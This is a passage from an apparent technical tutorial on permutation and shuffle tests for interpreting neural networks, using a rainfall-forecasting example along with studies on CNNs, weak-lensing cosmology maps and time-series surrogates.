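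The same study also tried averaging each feature map into one number, instead of shuffling it, and passing only the averages to the later layers. Shuffling a feature map doesn't change its average, so this removes spatial information from the later layers without any randomness.

Ring and zone shuffles suit problems with a natural geometry, such as the rings of defects on silicon wafers. For the ocean, the obvious zones are bands of latitude. The derivation above applies to each zone separately, so a weighted sum keeps the zone averages instead of only the overall average. Suppose accuracy is 75% on intact maps, 63% when the forecaster shuffles within bands, and 50% under a full shuffle. The network needed some information about where the warmth lay within each band to reach 75%, but the differences between bands were enough for 63%. The drops of 12 and 13 points don't measure the separate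 value of each source of information, because the sources may overlap and removing them in a different order could give different figures.

Shifting the whole field keeps the El Niño pattern intact but puts it in the wrong place. This is awkward for ocean maps because of land, as it was for the null maps in the previous section. It is easier to shift a single input, such as a terrain map relative to the weather fields above it. Most of these designs can also be used on time series, where the positions are time steps.

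### Exchanging values within a class

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, proposed a test that removes the relations between locations while leaving each location's own information untouched, which none of the shuffles so far does. They also proposed a simpler test for a different question.

Their first test permutes the labels. The forecaster would leave every ocean map intact, randomly reassign the "wet" and "dry" labels among the years, train a new network, and record its accuracy. Repeating this many times gives a null distribution, the range of accuracies to expect if the maps had no connection with rainfall. If the real network does better than nearly all of these, it has found some real class structure. Computational biologists had used this test widely, often on data with many measurements and few patients, where a flexible classifier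 can score well by chance. But a network that only averages the whole ocean could pass easily, so the test doesn't show whether a network uses the spatial arrangement of the maps.

The second test shuffles each feature's values within each class. In the rainfall example, a feature is the temperature in one cell. The forecaster shuffles the values of cell 1 among the wet years, then does the same for each of the other 999 cells, using a new random order each time. She then repeats the process for the dry years. Every value stays in its own cell and class, but each map now combines values from different years.

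A small example shows what this removes. Suppose winters are wet when two patches of ocean are both warm or both cold, and dry when one is warm and the other cold:

| | Wet years | Dry years |
|---|---|---|
| Intact (patch 1, patch 2) | ++, ++, −−, −− | +−, +−, −+, −+ |
| One possible result of the exchange | ++, +−, −+, −− | ++, +−, −+, −− |

Before the exchange, a rule that checks whether the signs match is always right. After it, each patch is still warm in half the wet years and half the dry years, but wet and dry years now look the same, so no rule can tell them apart with more than 50% accuracy. A full shuffle within each map would have left this relation intact, because swapping the two patches never turns a matching pair into a mismatched one.

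In general, write $P(x_1, \dots, x_m \mid c)$ for the joint distribution of the $m$ cells in class $c$. The exchange replaces it with

$$P(x_1 \mid c)\,P(x_2 \mid c)\cdots P(x_m \mid c)$$

which has the same distribution at every location and no dependence between locations within a class. The best possible classifier for such data adds up separate evidence from each cell:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{wet} \mid x)}{P(\text{dry} \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(\text{wet})}{P(\text{dry})} + \sum_j \log\frac{P(x_j \mid \text{wet})}{P(x_j \mid \text{dry})}$$

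A particular cell's tendency to be warm before wet winters is still just as useful for prediction. If a network does better on the intact maps, the extra accuracy must come from combinations of cells. The full shuffle removes the evidence from individual cells as well as from combinations, so it can't distinguish between them.

Ojala and Garriga evaluated the tests on real and synthetic data, and concluded that the second test clearly shows whether a classifier exploits dependence between features. Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2017), in *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets*, later applied it to ten standard data sets. With a support vector machine as the classifier, the result was significant at the 5% level for all but two of them, diabetes (p = 0.59) and soybean diseases (p = 0.26). With a random forest, the exceptions were diabetes and a set of credit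 applications, so the result depends on the classifier as well as the data. Henelius and colleagues took a p-value above 0.05 to mean that the classifier used no interactions, which is too strong a conclusion because the test could also miss a real effect in a small data set.

The exchange can make shuffled maps easier to classify than real ones. Suppose each of four cells averages +0.5 in wet years and −0.5 in dry years, and a random fluctuation with a standard deviation of 1 moves all four together. Averaging the cells doesn't reduce the fluctuation, so a rule that checks the sign of the average is right 69% of the time. After the exchange, each cell's fluctuation comes from a different year, so the standard deviation of the average's fluctuation falls to 0.5 and the same rule is right 84% of the time. Neighbouring patches of ocean do fluctuate together, so this effect could hide a network's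 use of other relations.

One remedy is to exchange values only in the training data and then test on intact examples, as Henelius and colleagues do in their method. In the example, the retrained rule would be tested on the same shared fluctuation as the original and score the same 69%. The test also requires classes, so a forecaster whose target is millimetres of rain has to group the years into a few bands first. Wide bands will leave some of the link between rainfall and temperature inside each band.

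### Moving groups of locations together

The within-class exchange shows whether a classifier uses relations between features, but not which ones. Henelius and colleagues extended it by dividing the features into groups. Features in the same group move together to another example of the same class, so the exchange breaks only the relations between groups.

They tested this on 1,000 artificial examples in two classes. Features 1 and 2 were informative only in combination, feature 3 was informative alone, and feature 4 was noise, so the right grouping is {1, 2}, {3}, {4}. Their search procedure found this grouping with both a support vector machine and a random forest, and accuracy fell clearly when features 1 and 2 were split. With naive Bayes, every grouping did equally well. This is correct, because naive Bayes assumes that features are independent and so can't use a combination of them.

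A support vector machine told Republicans from Democrats with 93.1% accuracy, using politicians' votes on 16 issues. The search grouped nine of the issues together, including missiles, aid to the Nicaraguan contras and crime, and left the other seven ungrouped. Henelius and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses relations among the nine and treats the other seven separately.

That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. A grouping passes if the original accuracy is no higher than the 95th percentile of the accuracies after permutation. The procedure looks for the largest number of groups that still passes, so it tends to stop at the limit of what the test can detect. The permuted range was 89.7% to 93.1%, so its upper end only just reached the original score. With 58 people in the test set, one extra mistake would have moved the accuracy by 1.7 points, so some weaker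 relations could easily have gone undetected.

The forecaster can use physics to choose groups of cells, such as the whole Pacific and the whole Indian Ocean, because searching for groups among 1,000 ocean cells would be impractical. Exchanging complete Indian Ocean maps among the wet years, and separately among the dry years, keeps the pattern inside each ocean but breaks the link between them. If a network retrained on these maps predicts intact years as well as before, that link isn't necessary for its accuracy. The forecaster could then split the Pacific into east and west and repeat the test. Grouping cells by region also avoids most of the problem of shared fluctuations, because neighbouring cells stay together.

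### Why a fixed shuffle may change nothing

A researcher who shuffles positions must choose whether to use the same shuffle for every map. A fresh shuffle gives each map its own random permutation, while a fixed shuffle applies one permutation to all of them, so the value from cell 12 might always move to cell 700. Although the maps look equally scrambled either way, a fixed shuffle removes no information if the researcher trains a new network on the scrambled maps, and it makes no difference for one common type of network.

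That type is the fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer has its own weight for every input. The first layer computes

$$h = \phi(Wx + b)$$

where $W$ is the matrix of weights, $b$ a list of constants and $\phi$ a simple function applied to each unit. A fixed shuffle replaces $x$ with $Px$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Undoing a permutation is the same as multiplying by its transpose, so $P^\top P = I$. Now give the new network the weights $W' = WP^\top$, which are the old weights with their columns in the shuffled order. Then

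$$W'(Px) + b = WP^\top P x + b = Wx + b$$

The first layer's output is unchanged, so the later layers can stay the same. The same argument applies when going from shuffled maps to intact ones. A fully connected network can therefore compute the same outputs from either version, and its best attainable fit is identical for both.

Training on the intact maps has no advantage either. The gradient of the error with respect to the first-layer weights is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ lists one error signal per unit. On shuffled maps it becomes $\delta (Px)^\top = \delta x^\top P^\top$, the same gradient with its columns reordered. If two networks start with weights that match up to this reordering, they therefore still match after every step. Researchers normally draw the starting weights independently from one distribution, so no ordering of the columns is more likely than another, and any difference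 in accuracy comes from chance.

If the fixed shuffle swaps cells 1 and 3 of the four-cell strip, a network that had learned $3x_1 + x_2$ would learn $3x_3 + x_2$ instead. Similarly, a fully connected rainfall network that relied entirely on the Niño3.4 region would still reach 75% after a fixed shuffle and retraining, so that score wouldn't show that location is unimportant.

Experimental results are consistent with the proof. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) applied the same permutation to every image in a set of handwritten digits. The fully connected network's accuracy was almost identical with and without the permutation throughout training. A convolutional network reached 99.5% accuracy on the intact digits, but on the permuted ones it learned more slowly, scored consistently lower, and did worse than the fully connected network throughout.

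Convolutional networks perform worse after a fixed shuffle because they can't adjust to the permutation: the small filters in their first layer use the same weights everywhere in the image. On an intact photograph, a 3 by 3 filter covers nine neighbouring pixels, and an edge detector that works in one corner works in the others. After the shuffle, those nine pixels come from scattered places in the original image, and the places are different at each filter position. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) likewise points out that methods that treat intact and shuffled images as equivalent ignore the local structure that makes natural images easier to learn from.

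For a convolutional network, a fixed shuffle with retraining measures how much the network gains from locality, meaning useful patterns among neighbours that recur in different places. In the digit experiment in *Position*, which used the convolutional network ResNet-50, a fixed shuffle did far less harm than a new shuffle for each image. The fixed shuffle kept all the information, and later layers could combine distant pixels, but no weights can undo a different shuffle for every image.

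Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, separated two benefits of locality. They used two sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct each input from a limited number of learned patterns. One was fully connected, while the other used Fourier transforms and could reuse a pattern at different positions. They scored each network by the share of variation it reproduced.

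| Images and network | Patterns allowed | Intact | Fixed shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, fully connected | 100 | 0.230 | 0.230 |
| 32 × 32, Fourier | 100 | 0.508 | 0.373 |
| 32 × 32, fully connected | 1,000 | 0.721 | 0.722 |
| 32 × 32, Fourier | 1,000 | 0.854 | 0.805 |
| 8 × 8, Fourier, low frequencies only | 200 | 0.816 | 0.671 |
| 8 × 8, Fourier, all frequencies | 200 | 0.987 | 0.986 |

The shuffle makes images rough, which limits how well a network restricted to low frequencies can perform, however many patterns it has. Using all frequencies removes this limit, but the network can no longer reuse one pattern in many places, so it needs more patterns to perform as well. On the small images, 200 patterns were enough to close the gap, but on the larger ones a gap remained even with 1,000.

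### Randomising phases

All the shuffles of positions keep the values and change their arrangement. Phase randomisation keeps one precisely defined part of the arrangement and lets the values change. A Fourier transform writes a map as a sum of waves of different lengths and directions. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall:

$$X_k = A_k e^{i\phi_k}$$

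The power spectrum is the average of $A_k^2$ for waves of each length. The researcher adds a random angle to every phase and transforms back, leaving the amplitudes, and therefore the power spectrum, unchanged. (Waves $k$ and $-k$ need opposite angles, or the new map will contain imaginary numbers.) *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (2026) applies this method to photographs, and notes that independent random phases remove all correlation between different Fourier coefficients without changing their average strengths.

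The strip 2, 2, 0, 0 is a constant 1 plus a single wave. Moving that wave's crest onto the first cell gives approximately 2.41, 1, −0.41, 1, which includes new values that no shuffle could have produced. The position rule's result changes from 8 to 8.2, but the relation rule's result is still exactly 4. The relation rule sums the products of neighbouring pairs, and the power spectrum determines any such sum. Phase randomisation therefore keeps the average relation between pairs of cells at every distance. It breaks up patterns that depend on many waves lining up, such as a sharp edge or an isolated peak.

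Cosmologists like the method because its best possible score is known. In *Cosmological constraints from HSC survey first-year data using deep learning*, Lu, Haiman and Li (2023) studied weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by the gravity of matter in front of them. They trained a convolutional network on simulated maps of that matter to estimate, among other things, how much matter the universe contains and how clumpy it is. They then applied the network to real data from the Subaru telescope's Hyper Suprime-Cam survey. Its uncertainty was 2.5 times smaller than the power spectrum's for the amount of matter, and 1.3 times smaller for the clumpiness.

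The network might have found information that the power spectrum misses, or it might have overfitted its training maps and become overconfident. To distinguish these possibilities, Lu and colleagues randomised the phases of the simulated maps, using the same random angles for all four distance ranges to preserve the relations between those maps. The randomised maps contain no useful information beyond the power spectrum, so no method should beat it. A network that did would be underestimating its errors, and one that did worse than the power spectrum would be failing to use some of the available information.

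The network's uncertainties on the randomised maps were almost identical to those of the power spectrum, apart from a small shift in clumpiness. On intact maps, its uncertainties were smaller and lay entirely inside the others. This is more informative than an ordinary drop in accuracy because the score after randomisation matched the theoretical prediction. The limit isn't exact, because it assumes that the maps have no preferred direction, and randomising the phases preserves any statistical link between the strengths of different waves. Still, the test would probably have revealed serious overconfidence.

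It is harder to determine how much information lies beyond the power spectrum. *C3NN-SBI* (2026) built networks restricted to relations among a chosen number of points. In simulated lensing maps without measurement noise, adding three-point relations to two-point ones raised a combined measure of precision by a median of 75%, and adding four-point relations raised it by another 31%. Yet the four-point network did only slightly better than pair correlations measured directly from the maps, which the paper attributes to a shortage of training simulations. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from making up for the networks' poor use of pair correlations.

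Shuffling all the pixels of a lensing map keeps the histogram of values but flattens the power spectrum, roughly the reverse of phase randomisation. Aymerich, Kacprzak and Refregier (2025), in *Interpretability of deep-learning methods applied to large-scale structure surveys*, trained a convolutional network on maps shuffled this way. The network lost a good deal of precision but, to their surprise, still did about as well as a separate network given only the power spectrum.

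The shuffle leaves some spatial information in place, although they describe it as removing all of it. They had smoothed the maps beforehand, so each pixel was an average over its surroundings. Smoothing lowers the peaks of tiny clumps more than those of large ones, so the histogram of a smoothed map, which the shuffle preserves, still reflects the size of the map's structures. Smoothing or coarsening any data before shuffling will leave some information about its arrangement in the same way.

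Aymerich and colleagues also gave the network the complete Fourier transform of each map, including both amplitudes and phases, from which the original map can be reconstructed exactly. Precision still fell significantly, because convolutional networks are suited to ordinary images. In any of this section's retrained tests, then, a network may do worse on transformed data because of the new format and not because information is missing. A result is easier to interpret when performance doesn't fall. The network did essentially as well with only the Fourier amplitudes and the densest regions of each map as it did with the whole map, so those two inputs together were enough.

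## Running the shuffle test and interpreting the loss of accuracy

Running the shuffle takes a few lines of code once the forecaster has chosen which structure to remove, but interpreting the result is harder. A network can lose accuracy because the shuffled maps differ from its training data, rather than because they lack information. A detail of the network's design can also keep its accuracy from falling.

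### The procedure

1. State the hypothesis before running anything. It should name the structure that the network supposedly uses, the shuffle that removes it, and the result that would count against it.
2. Choose between a test-time shuffle, which gives shuffled inputs to the trained network, and a retrained shuffle, which trains new networks on shuffled inputs.
3. Draw many shuffles. Several hundred are cheap at test time. Each retrained shuffle needs a new network, so five or ten may have to do, with the same number of new networks trained on intact inputs for comparison.
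4. Score the same test examples in every run, so that no run benefits from an easier set.
5. Calculate the loss of accuracy, with an interval that reflects the limited number of test examples.
6. Calculate a permutation p-value. If $b$ of $m$ shuffled runs score at least as well as the intact run, then $p = (1+b)/(1+m)$.
7. Report the score of a simple model that receives only what the shuffle preserves, such as the average or the histogram of each map.

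The four-cell strip shows why one shuffle isn't enough. Suppose every wet year has the values 2, 2, 0, 0 and every dry year has 0, 0, 2, 2. The network predicts "wet" if the first two cells add up to more than 2, predicts "dry" if they add up to less, and guesses at random if they add up to exactly 2. On intact strips it is always right. Now the forecaster applies one fixed shuffle to all the test strips. Six pairs of cells are equally likely to end up in the first two positions. The original pair leaves accuracy at 100%, the opposite pair makes every prediction wrong, and the other four give 50%. The average is 50%, but a study that draws only one shuffle could report 0%, 50% or 100%. If each strip gets its own fresh shuffle instead, accuracy varies much less from run to run when the test set is large.

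### A worked example

Suppose the forecaster has 40 held-out years and the rainfall network is right in 30 of them. She runs a test-time shuffle 999 times, with fresh shuffles for every map. For year $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the intact forecast was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let $s_i$ be the fraction of shuffled forecasts that were right. The loss is the average difference:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - s_i)$$

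If the shuffled forecasts for each year are right half the time, the difference is +0.5 in 30 years and −0.5 in 10, so the loss is 25 percentage points. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the standard error is $0.44/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.07$ and the 95% interval runs from about 11 to 39 points. More shuffles wouldn't narrow the interval much, since most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 years. The calculation treats the years as independent. If they came from a handful of climate simulations, the forecaster should resample whole simulations to get the interval.

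To calculate the p-value, she counts how many of the 999 runs got at least 30 years right. Guessing by coin toss would get that many right about once in 900 runs, so suppose one run did. Then $p = (1+1)/(1+999) = 0.002$, and luck in drawing the shuffles is a poor explanation for the loss.

A low p-value is evidence only against the idea that the real arrangement of each map is just another random one. Nobody believes that about the ocean, where neighbouring cells have similar temperatures. A network that merely malfunctions on rough maps would also get a low p-value.

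When networks are retrained on shuffled inputs, the p-value has to be calculated differently because the networks vary as well as the shuffles. With five networks trained on intact inputs and five on shuffled inputs, there are 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five. If every network trained on intact inputs scores higher than every network trained on shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. With only one network of each kind, the p-value can't be lower than 1/2.

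The simple model shows how much accuracy could remain after shuffling. Suppose a regression that uses only the ocean's average temperature is right in 60% of the years. If a retrained network reaches only 52% on shuffled maps, it has failed to use information that the maps still contain. The gap between its 75% accuracy on unshuffled maps and 52% then overstates the value of the spatial arrangement, and the gap between 75% and 60% is a better estimate.

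Raw percentages can mislead when chance is high. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, compared data sets with very different numbers of classes, so they rescaled accuracy to make chance 0 and the intact score 1:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{A_{\text{shuffled}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

A rainfall network that falls from 75% to 60% has kept four-fifths of its raw accuracy, but only 40% of its advantage over guessing.

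### Test-time or retrained

A test-time shuffle examines the network that the forecaster intends to use. Its weakness is that a shuffled ocean, with jumps of 2°C between neighbouring cells, is unlike anything in the training data (off-distribution). Suppose the network's real forecasts depend only on the average temperature, but it also contains a unit that responds to sharp differences between neighbours. This unit outputs zero on real maps, so training never corrected it. On shuffled maps it responds everywhere and pushes every forecast to "dry". Accuracy drops to 50%, even though the network did not use spatial arrangement to forecast real winters.

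The forecaster can check the outputs for this. If nearly every shuffled map gets the same answer, or the outputs lie far outside their usual range, the strangeness of the maps is a likely cause of the lost accuracy. She can also try a shuffle that keeps the maps smooth, such as shifting the whole field.

Burgert and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to separate the two explanations. They cut photographs into a six-by-six grid of blocks, shuffled the blocks, and tested networks trained on unshuffled photographs. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28% of its original accuracy, one trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, and people kept 76%. The modern recipe may have made the network less dependent on the shapes that the shuffle destroys. But it also blanks out parts of the training pictures and pastes pieces of one into another, so the network had already been trained on broken-up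 images. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of resemblance between training and test may have affected their results.

Training a new network on shuffled inputs largely avoids the problem. Its score shows how well a network of that design can do without the spatial arrangement, but the original network may still have used the arrangement even if it didn't need to.

*Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information* (2020) was an early study of shuffling inside networks. Its baseline was VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. In the last 30% of the convolutional layers, the researchers shuffled either the positions within each feature map or the order of the feature maps.

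| Training | Testing | Accuracy, positions shuffled | Accuracy, order of feature maps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Intact | Shuffled | 23.5% | 1.0% |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 74.1% | 67.6% |
| Shuffled | Intact | 73.7% | 67.8% |

The test-time shuffle alone suggests that the network depended heavily on positions in its last layers, but after retraining, the network was just as accurate without them. Both results are correct, because the first describes one trained network and the second describes what the task requires. Retraining recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy lost by shuffling the order of the feature maps.

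The researchers concluded that later layers don't need spatial information. The arrangement of the photograph may still matter, because each value in the last layers already summarises a sizeable area of the picture. The shape of an ear or a wheel can therefore survive in a value wherever the shuffle puts it. Extending the shuffle towards the input lowered accuracy further. A network retrained with the last 54% of its layers shuffled reached 71.4%, and one with the last 77% shuffled reached 57.1%.

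Running both tests on the rainfall network makes sense if the computing budget allows. A loss of accuracy in both would suggest that the arrangement holds useful information and that the original network used it. If only the test-time score falls, the network may have used the arrangement without needing it, or it may have scored poorly because the shuffled maps were unlike those it was trained on.

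### Handwritten digits

For its digit experiment, *Position* retrained networks on shuffled images. The table gives the test errors of networks trained on 10,000 images with stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method. The researchers kept the version of each network with the best cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises confident mistakes most.

| Network | Intact | Fixed shuffle | Fresh shuffles |
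|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 6.0% | 46.0% |
| Fully connected | 3.3% | 3.2% | 49.7% |

ResNet-50's 46% error in this experiment is only slightly better than guessing. The first discussion above mistakenly compared it with the 90% error expected from guessing among ten digits, but the networks were evidently sorting the digits into two groups, so guessing would give an error of about 50%. *Position* doesn't give the number of classes here, but it describes the fully connected network's error of 49% to 50% as near random guessing, which makes sense only if there are two classes of about equal size. The paper also states its theoretical limit on the error for two-class problems, and in other experiments it merges the ten classes of its data sets into two.

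The result depends heavily on the chance level. With chance accuracy at 50%, ResNet-50 kept (54.0 − 50)/(97.8 − 50), or 8%, of its advantage over guessing under fresh shuffles. With chance wrongly set at 10%, the same formula gives 50%.

The remaining 8% may still be real. Under fresh shuffles, ResNet-50's error was between 43.7% and 46.0% in all four training set-ups, and the standard error is only about half a point if the test set was the standard 10,000 images. The total amount of ink is still one possible source. The fully connected network could have used the ink too, but it would have had to learn to give every pixel the same weight, whereas ResNet-50 averages over positions by design. A simple model given only the amount of ink would show how much accuracy the ink alone can provide, but the paper doesn't include one.

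The paper isn't entirely clear about whether each image had its own shuffle or the training set had one shuffle and the test set another. The theoretical limit helps to settle this because the researchers calculate it from the training images alone. For the fully connected network, it was 0.142 both on intact images and under a fixed shuffle, but 0.532 in the last condition. A single shuffle of the whole training set would have left it at 0.142, so the training images must have had different shuffles.

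The fixed shuffle caused a small but consistent loss of accuracy in ResNet-50, whose error rose by 2.7 to 3.8 points across the four set-ups. The fully connected network's error hardly changed, as expected from the proof in the previous section.

### Maps of matter in the universe

Aymerich and colleagues also retrained the networks in their weak-lensing study. They added a step before the first convolutional layer that altered the maps during both training and prediction, so the networks never had access to the missing information. They scored each network mainly by the uncertainty in its estimate of S8, which combines how much matter the universe contains with how clumpy that matter is.

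As the previous section described, the network trained on shuffled pixels did about as well as one given only the power spectrum. Two inputs can be equally useful without containing the same information. To find out how much they overlap, a researcher could train a network on both together. If it did better than the networks trained on either one alone, each input must have contributed information the other lacked.

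The study's Fourier transforms showed that a network can do worse even when its input has lost no information, and a second experiment suggests the same. Each simulated survey has four maps, one for each range of redshift, which indicates how far away the galaxies are. The researchers randomly shuffled the order of the maps in one condition and added them together into a single map in another. The network did worse with the shuffled maps than with the combined map.

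But the shuffled maps contain at least as much information as the sum, because adding the four maps in any order gives the same result. The network could have done this in its first layer by giving the maps equal weights. It evidently didn't find that solution, or another as good, during training, so at least part of the loss from shuffling redshifts must come from difficulty in learning. Aymerich and colleagues likewise conclude that badly presented data can cause errors. Difficulty in learning could also explain some of the loss from the pixel shuffle, and training a network directly on each map's histogram would help to show whether it does.

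A shuffle test on simulations can only show what matters in those simulations. Aymerich and colleagues found that adding the maps together hardly affected precision, which seems to suggest that distance is unimportant, but they attributed this to their simplified simulations. The result changed when they included intrinsic alignment, a tendency of galaxies to line up with one another for reasons unrelated to lensing.

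They also trained each network only once, because repeating every condition would have taken too much computing time. Their error bars therefore include uncertainty from the statistical analysis after training, but not random variation between training runs. This makes small differences between conditions uncertain, including the apparent tie between shuffled pixels and the power spectrum. Large differences are probably reliable. Zhong, Gatti and Jain (2024), in *Improving Convolutional Neural Networks for Cosmological Fields with Random Permutation*, repeated the training in a few cases on similar maps and found that the error barely changed, though their networks were much simpler.

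### Edges between blocks

A block shuffle creates sharp lines between the blocks, and a network might respond to them. Some of the loss of accuracy could therefore come from these lines rather than from breaking up the image.

To control for this, Burgert and colleagues shuffled the blocks of a photograph, copied a two-pixel-wide strip along every block boundary, and pasted only these strips onto the intact photograph. The result has the lines of the shuffled version but is otherwise unchanged. With an 8×8 grid on a picture 224 pixels wide, the strips cover about 12% of the picture. The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each network kept. The last column divides the loss from the lines by the loss from the full shuffle.

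| Network | Grid | Lines only | Blocks shuffled | Loss from lines ÷ loss from shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 4 × 4 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 42% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 8 × 8 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 49% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 4 × 4 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 8 × 8 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 68% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4 × 4 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 30% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8 × 8 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 14% |

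Burgert and colleagues rightly conclude that the lines alone don't explain the loss, because shuffling did more harm in every case. But the lines also did a lot of harm. On the finer grid, they could account for most of the modern ResNet-50's loss but very little of the loss in ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network). The two models have almost the same score after shuffling, 0.34 and 0.35, so without the control they would seem to depend equally on the arrangement of the blocks.

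The percentages are only a rough guide, because the pasted strips in the control also remove a little shape information by interrupting the outlines of objects, and the effects of lines and shuffling may not simply add together. A cleaner comparison would blank out the same strips in both the intact and the shuffled pictures, so that only the order of the blocks differs. For the rainfall forecaster, this could mean setting the cells along each block boundary to zero. Lines should matter less when a new network is trained on shuffled inputs, because it can learn to ignore them.

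### Networks that cannot notice the shuffle

Some designs guarantee that a shuffle will have no effect. Many image classifiers end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average, so shuffling the positions within each map just before this step does not change the predictions.

Lee and Kim (2026), in *Keyed Nonlinear Transform*, used this property to protect patients' privacy. In their system, a hospital runs the first part of a network on an X-ray, rearranges the 49 positions (seven by seven) of the resulting feature maps using a secret key, and sends them to an outside server for diagnosis. Averaged over 14 chest conditions, the chance that the system ranked an X-ray showing a condition above one that didn't was 75.9% both with and without the rearrangement.

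The classifier would have produced the same tie on any task, so these two figures don't show that location is unimportant in chest X-rays. They also don't show the effect of shuffling the X-ray itself, which would disrupt the small filters in the earlier layers, before the averaging.

The same kind of feature map does contain useful information about position when a task needs it. Lee and Kim also used their full method, which changes the values as well as the positions, to outline skin lesions. The overlap with the correct outlines (1 is perfect) was 0.71 when the system restored the original order first, and 0.54 when they trained the outlining network on rearranged features without restoring the order. The shuffle was fixed, so it destroyed no information, but this network processed each position in the same way and could not undo the shuffle.

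The forecaster can check whether the network ignores the arrangement by comparing its raw outputs for each map before and after the shuffle. If they agree to many decimal places, either the network's design or the rule it learned ignores the arrangement. Repeating the test on an untrained copy shows which of the two is responsible, because a design that ignores the arrangement does so with any weights. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence, because a network can change many of its answers and still get the same number of maps right.

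### When shuffling improves the network

A retrained network can even do better with shuffling than without it. Zhong and colleagues added random shuffles to the deep layers of a network that estimates S8 from lensing maps. Each position in these layers summarises a patch of sky, so the shuffle keeps the detail within patches and breaks up the relations between distant ones. Together with a mixture of two kinds of pooling, the shuffles tightened the constraints on S8 by 30% in simulated surveys.

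The relations between distant patches contain some information about the universe, which Zhong and colleagues say their method discards. The gain comes from regularisation, which means discouraging a network from fitting accidents in its training data. The maps are noisy and there were only a few thousand of them, so a network can easily fit coincidences in how distant patches line up. New random arrangements make these coincidences useless and act like extra training data.

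Retraining on shuffled inputs therefore measures the information lost minus any benefit to training. If the arrangement adds 5 points of accuracy but fitting coincidences lowers the intact network's accuracy by 8, the shuffled network will score 3 points higher, and the arrangement will appear harmful. A researcher can detect this by repeating the comparison with larger training sets, because the loss from fitting coincidences should shrink as the data grow, while the benefit of the arrangement remains. When more data aren't available, the researcher can regularise the intact network in a way that leaves the arrangement unchanged, and see whether it then outperforms the shuffled one.

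The rainfall forecaster has perhaps 150 years of observations to train on, far fewer than the number of maps the cosmologists had. If her retrained network loses no accuracy under a full shuffle, it may simply have had too few years of data to learn where El Niño occurs.

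## Shuffling the order of time steps

Shuffling a time series, such as a patient's heart rate or a city's hourly electricity use, moves time steps instead of cells, and time has a direction. A reservoir fills over months and can empty in a day, so its record played backwards would describe something that doesn't happen. Neighbouring time steps also tend to be strongly correlated, so a full shuffle produces jumps that real series rarely contain. However, a trend or seasonal cycle can remain after a rearrangement that looks drastic.

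### Eight values rearranged

Suppose a new factory's electricity use over two years, quarter by quarter, is 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, 7, 8, 6. It grows from one year to the next and peaks in each third quarter. The lag-one correlation measures how closely each value resembles the next one. If $d_t$ is the difference between the value at step $t$ and the mean, then

$$r_1 = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{7} d_t\,d_{t+1}}{\sum_{t=1}^{8} d_t^2} = \frac{21.25}{42} = 0.51$$

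The trend (the slope of the best-fitting straight line) is 0.86 per quarter. The table shows how six alterations affect these figures. For the random alterations, the rows give the average over all possible results. The "ends joined" column also counts the last and first values as neighbours.

| Version | Series | Mean | Lag-one correlation | Ends joined | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, 7, 8, 6 | 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.38 | +0.86 |
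| Full shuffle | random | 4.5 | −0.13 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Blocks of two shuffled | random | 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Reversal | 6, 8, 7, 5, 2, 4, 3, 1 | 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.38 | −0.86 |
| Halves exchanged | 5, 7, 8, 6, 1, 3, 4, 2 | 4.5 | 0.41 | 0.38 | −0.67 |
| Circular shift by one | 6, 1, 3, 4, 2, 5, 7, 8 | 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.38 | +0.57 |
| Phase randomisation | random, with new values | 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0 |

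A full shuffle removes the trend and the correlation. Shuffling blocks of two quarters keeps nearly half of the correlation, and longer blocks would keep more. Reversal keeps all of it but turns growth into decline. Exchanging the halves also reverses the trend, but each half is a complete year, so use still peaks in the third quarter. After this exchange, a model that relied only on the season would do about as well as before, while one that relied on the latest level would make large errors. The circular shift, which moves the last value to the front, keeps most of the growth but makes the seasonal pattern one quarter late.

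### Surrogate series

Reversal, circular shifts and phase randomisation all preserve the power spectrum, so the correlation with the ends joined stays at 0.38. Phase randomisation works the same way on a series as on a map, and it treats the series as a loop. The factory's growth from 1 to 6 is therefore followed by a sudden fall back to 1 where the ends join, and the random phases spread the effect of that fall over the whole surrogate. Removing a strong trend first avoids this.

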